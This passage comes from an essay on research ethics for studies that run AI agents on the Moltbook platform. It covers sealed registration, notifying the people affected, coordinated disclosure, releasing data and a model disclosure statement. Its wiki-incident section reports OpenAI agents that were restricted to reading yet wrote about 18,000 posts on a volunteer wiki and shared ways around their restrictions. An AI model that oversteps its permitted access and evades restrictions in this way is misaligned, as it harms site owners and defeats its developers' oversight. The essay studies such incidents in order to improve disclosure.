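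**A sealed registration** commits the team to its plan without revealing its accounts. The team lists its accounts, posts and dates in a file, uses a program to compute a short fingerprint of the file, and publishes the fingerprint. After the study it releases the file, and anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. If the file contains little more than an account name, someone could compute the fingerprint of every name on Moltbook and identify the team's account, so the file should also include a long random string. A dishonest team could register several files and release only the one that suits its results, unless the registry lists everything each team has sealed. Sealing helps readers of the paper but gives operators no information while the study is running.

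**Telling only the platform** is more useful during the study. Moltbook could answer complaints, stop the accounts and exclude agents whose operators had opted out. Without revealing the probes, it could also announce that researchers will run some unnamed accounts this month, which would let operators withdraw. Operators would still have to trust an agreement they hadn't seen between the researchers and Meta.

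Telling the platform, operators or the public does not replace consent where a study needs it. For most unlabelled studies, a sensible minimum would be to tell the platform and set a date for full disclosure.

### About 18,000 posts on a volunteer wiki

Sometimes outsiders discover an experiment before anyone discloses it. In late August 2026, researchers searching the web for unauthorised agent activity came across DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. On this and a few other wikis, they found about 18,000 posts by agents, many of which identified themselves as OpenAI's.

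The finders, who include Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, presented their evidence on 4 September in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They think OpenAI gave the agents timed questions to answer from the web and meant to let them read sites but not write on them. The agents found a way to write anyway. Many faced questions that earlier agents had already answered, so they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

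The finders released a searchable copy of the posts and a full download. They rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, tried to remove personal information, and left out human activity except for moderators deleting agents' posts. They also warned readers that visiting the original site would publicly log their IP addresses. *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the published dataset holds 14,666 edits, so outsiders can check about four-fifths of the total.

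The finders believe, partly from the wiki's public visit logs, that OpenAI discovered the message board in June. Addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared in the logs on 21 June. The agents stopped editing the next day, after making edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, and returned only briefly, on 1 and 2 July. Thirty-three OpenAI-linked addresses visited on 26 June. It is reasonable to infer that somebody at OpenAI noticed and stepped in, though the logs can't show what visitors understood, and the task might have ended by itself.

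In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters journalists Seetharaman and Satter cite two people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. OpenAI said it could not respond to a report it had not seen, and that Reuters and the people who wrote the report had refused its request for access. It denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

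A day later OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident". *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) quotes the company as saying it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, "largely as a research question". It had therefore reported such behaviour in research publications. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company did not say when it had learned of the activity.

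Researchers running their own agents could easily make the same mistake. If they treat an agent's strange behaviour as a finding, they will naturally save it for the paper, but the person whose site the agent is filling needs to know the same day.

### What the wiki's owner was owed

DseWiki belongs to Helmut Leitner, a software developer in Graz, Austria. According to Cornelißen, the agents created about 4,584 pages there, compared with 2,640 that people had written since 2001. At the peak, a moderator deleted around 100 pages a day by hand while agents added about 400. The agents replaced the front page with lists of links nine times, and each time somebody restored it. *書き込み禁止のAIが外部Wikiに1万8000回投稿、人間が削除しても止まらず* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that repairs continued for about five weeks after the agents stopped. On 4 September, Leitner began requiring a password to edit.

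If OpenAI knew about the posts in June, it should have told Leitner privately straight away whose agents had made them, whether the agents had stopped and which pages they had created. With that list, he could have used a script to remove the pages. Deleting 4,584 pages by hand would take about 38 hours at half a minute each, so it would have been fair for OpenAI to offer help or payment. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI was still notifying affected parties in September, but it isn't clear whether they included Leitner.

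The finders owed Leitner a warning too, because their report would draw attention to a site that anyone could edit. His notice about passwords is timestamped 8:52 on the morning of publication, so he may have heard about the report in advance.

Reporting rules might not have helped him. Nolan writes that no American law required disclosure. The EU's AI Act gives providers of the general-purpose models classed as riskiest 15 days to report serious incidents, and two days for the worst. The European Commission confirmed receiving a report about the wiki but would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code OpenAI signed sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category well. These reports also go to a regulator, so the owner of a small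 site may never see them.

OpenAI published its own procedure on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a little more investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may need to notify somebody outside the company, have no fixed timetable. But a company can contact the affected person on the first day, even if its investigation takes months.

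A research team should notify those affected by an incident before it finishes investigating. Within a day of discovering the incident, it can tell them what it knows, what it doesn't know yet, how to limit the damage and when it will write again. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events as incidents if they caused harm or could have. This definition is useful because a team often can't see the damage. If a probe publishes an operator's address and the team deletes it after a minute, the team should still tell the operator, since other agents may have saved the address.

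### Finding operators after the study

Direct messages and public notices won't reach every operator a team needs to debrief, but the company that provides an agent's model may know which account to contact. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace an agent that is causing harm. An authorised investigator places a distinctive phrase in something the agent will read and notes the time. The model's provider then searches its logs from around that time for the phrase and identifies the account. In the paper's tests, exact phrases worked almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying to avoid detection.

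To debrief an operator, the provider could forward the team's message without revealing who the operator was. But Chocron and colleagues designed the method for police, platform abuse teams and similar bodies. It doesn't work for agents whose models run entirely on the operator's own machines, and it requires a company to search its customers' private logs. Such a search would be excessive if the team had only posted an ordinary question, but reasonable if its post had caused agents to leak passwords.

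In the debriefing, the team shouldn't promise that it can erase everything. DseWiki keeps every edit longer than 64 characters, so the finders could rebuild pages that a moderator had deleted. Before telling operators that its posts are gone, the team should check the platform's edit history and any public archives.

### Warning the affected party before publishing

Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately, give it time to prepare a fix, and then publish, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Under its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, for example, OpenAI prefers to report through private channels, such as a vendor's security email address, and avoids public bug trackers by default.

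Telling the platform before publishing works well for some findings about agents. If a team discovers that outsiders can alter Moltbook's instruction file, Moltbook can fix the flaw, and publishing first would help attackers.

Other findings have no obvious fix. Suppose agents tend to believe a false claim if several accounts repeat it. No single company can patch this, because the weakness may come from the models, the operators' settings and the way Moltbook displays votes. A team can still send its draft to Moltbook, the makers of OpenClaw and the main model providers. The team should set a publication date that doesn't depend on their agreement, perhaps 30 days after it sends the draft.

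Warning thousands of operators privately is also unrealistic. Many have no known contact address, and a warning sent to a few thousand people will probably reach attackers too. The team can first publish practical advice, such as which setting to change, and hold back the exact wording of the harmful posts for a few weeks.

The wiki case raises a different problem because the responsible party was not the one affected. The maker of ordinary software is responsible for its flaws and can fix them. Here the damaged site was Leitner's, but the agents were apparently OpenAI's, and according to the insiders the company had already kept the matter quiet. Giving OpenAI the full report early might have corrected mistakes, but it would also have given the company time to pressure employees who had talked to journalists.

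Reuters got OpenAI's response to some of the material the day before publication, when the company disputed that the agents' tampering with the site was hacking. Getting a response at that stage is a fair compromise, since it lets the company answer specific claims without controlling the timing. A long delay would have protected few people, because the agents had mostly stopped in June. But OpenAI might still have needed to block a trick for getting around its network restrictions, so the finders could reasonably have delayed publishing that detail alone.

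Publication also led to further discoveries. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding more sites that agents had used. Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Agenten* (2026) reports that they had found over 20 by 10 September, including universities' link-shortening services. The owners might otherwise never have learned whose agents had used their sites.

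### Releasing data about agents

Publishing a study's data lets others check its claims, but may reveal personal details about operators. The finders had an unusually good case for releasing theirs, because they were accusing a powerful company that had not yet confirmed anything, and their data consisted mostly of agents discussing test questions. A typical Moltbook study has less need to publish every post, and its data are more likely to mention an operator's family or job.

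Removing names doesn't protect operators while the original posts are still searchable. Redaction software can also miss personal details. If 500 posts contained them and the software caught 98% of those posts, it would still miss ten. A team can publish counts and coded records, share the full text only with researchers who agree not to identify anyone, and delete owners' handles once it has debriefed them.

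Data are hard to withdraw after release. Gautam and colleagues, whose ethics statement acknowledges that operators may not have consented, published their Moltbook archive under a licence that lets anyone copy and redistribute it. Their software re-exports a post for about a week to pick up changes. If an operator deletes an embarrassing post a month after it was written, the archive and every copy of it may still contain the post. A team releasing similar data should give operators a way to request removal and publish a list of withdrawn records, so that people who already have the data can delete those records.

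Visit logs need particular care because they record people's activity. Counting visits from one company's network, as the finders did, reveals little about any employee, but a list of individual addresses and times could show what a particular person read and when.

### Using results obtained without consent

Other researchers must then decide whether they may use the results of a study whose subjects never consented. Citing the study rewards the people who ran it, but ignoring it may leave the public without a warning. The dispute over publishing the Zurich results involved much the same trade-off.

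Reusing the data from an experiment is harder to justify if it adds to the original harm. A researcher can cite Zenity's visit counts as evidence that agents follow strangers' links, and leave out its public map of where those agents ran. Analysing the raw address log would add to the harm, because it would expose the same operators again. In either case, the researcher should state how the original team got its data. If a study with consent answers the same question, the researcher should use that study instead.

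The original team should meet a higher standard because it benefits most from publication. A journal could require the team to contact the operators it can reach and remove the data of anyone who objects. If the results reveal an urgent danger, the team can publish a short warning first and the full paper after completing these steps.

### A model disclosure statement

The statement below, with invented figures, is for the study in which two labelled probes ask questions on Moltbook for 14 days. Once the study is over, the team could put the statement in the paper, on its website and in the probes' profiles.

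> A university team ran two AI agents on Moltbook for 14 days in March, using public research funds. Both account names identified them as research accounts. Moltbook agreed in writing before the study. The university's ethics board treated operators as human subjects and exempted the questions as a low-risk survey, and the team did not ask operators for consent in advance. The agents posted 249 questions and replies, and 212 other agents answered. A person approved every message and blocked another 31. The team did not knowingly make any false statement. When one operator complained about the cost of a long exchange, the team paused both agents for a day, refunded $4 and deleted the replies from its data. The public files contain counts and coded records, without operators' handles or the text of posts. Operators can ask the team to delete their agents' data until 30 June, using the form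 on the project's website. Because the accounts were labelled as research accounts, agents may answer other accounts differently. Some of the replies may have come from people.
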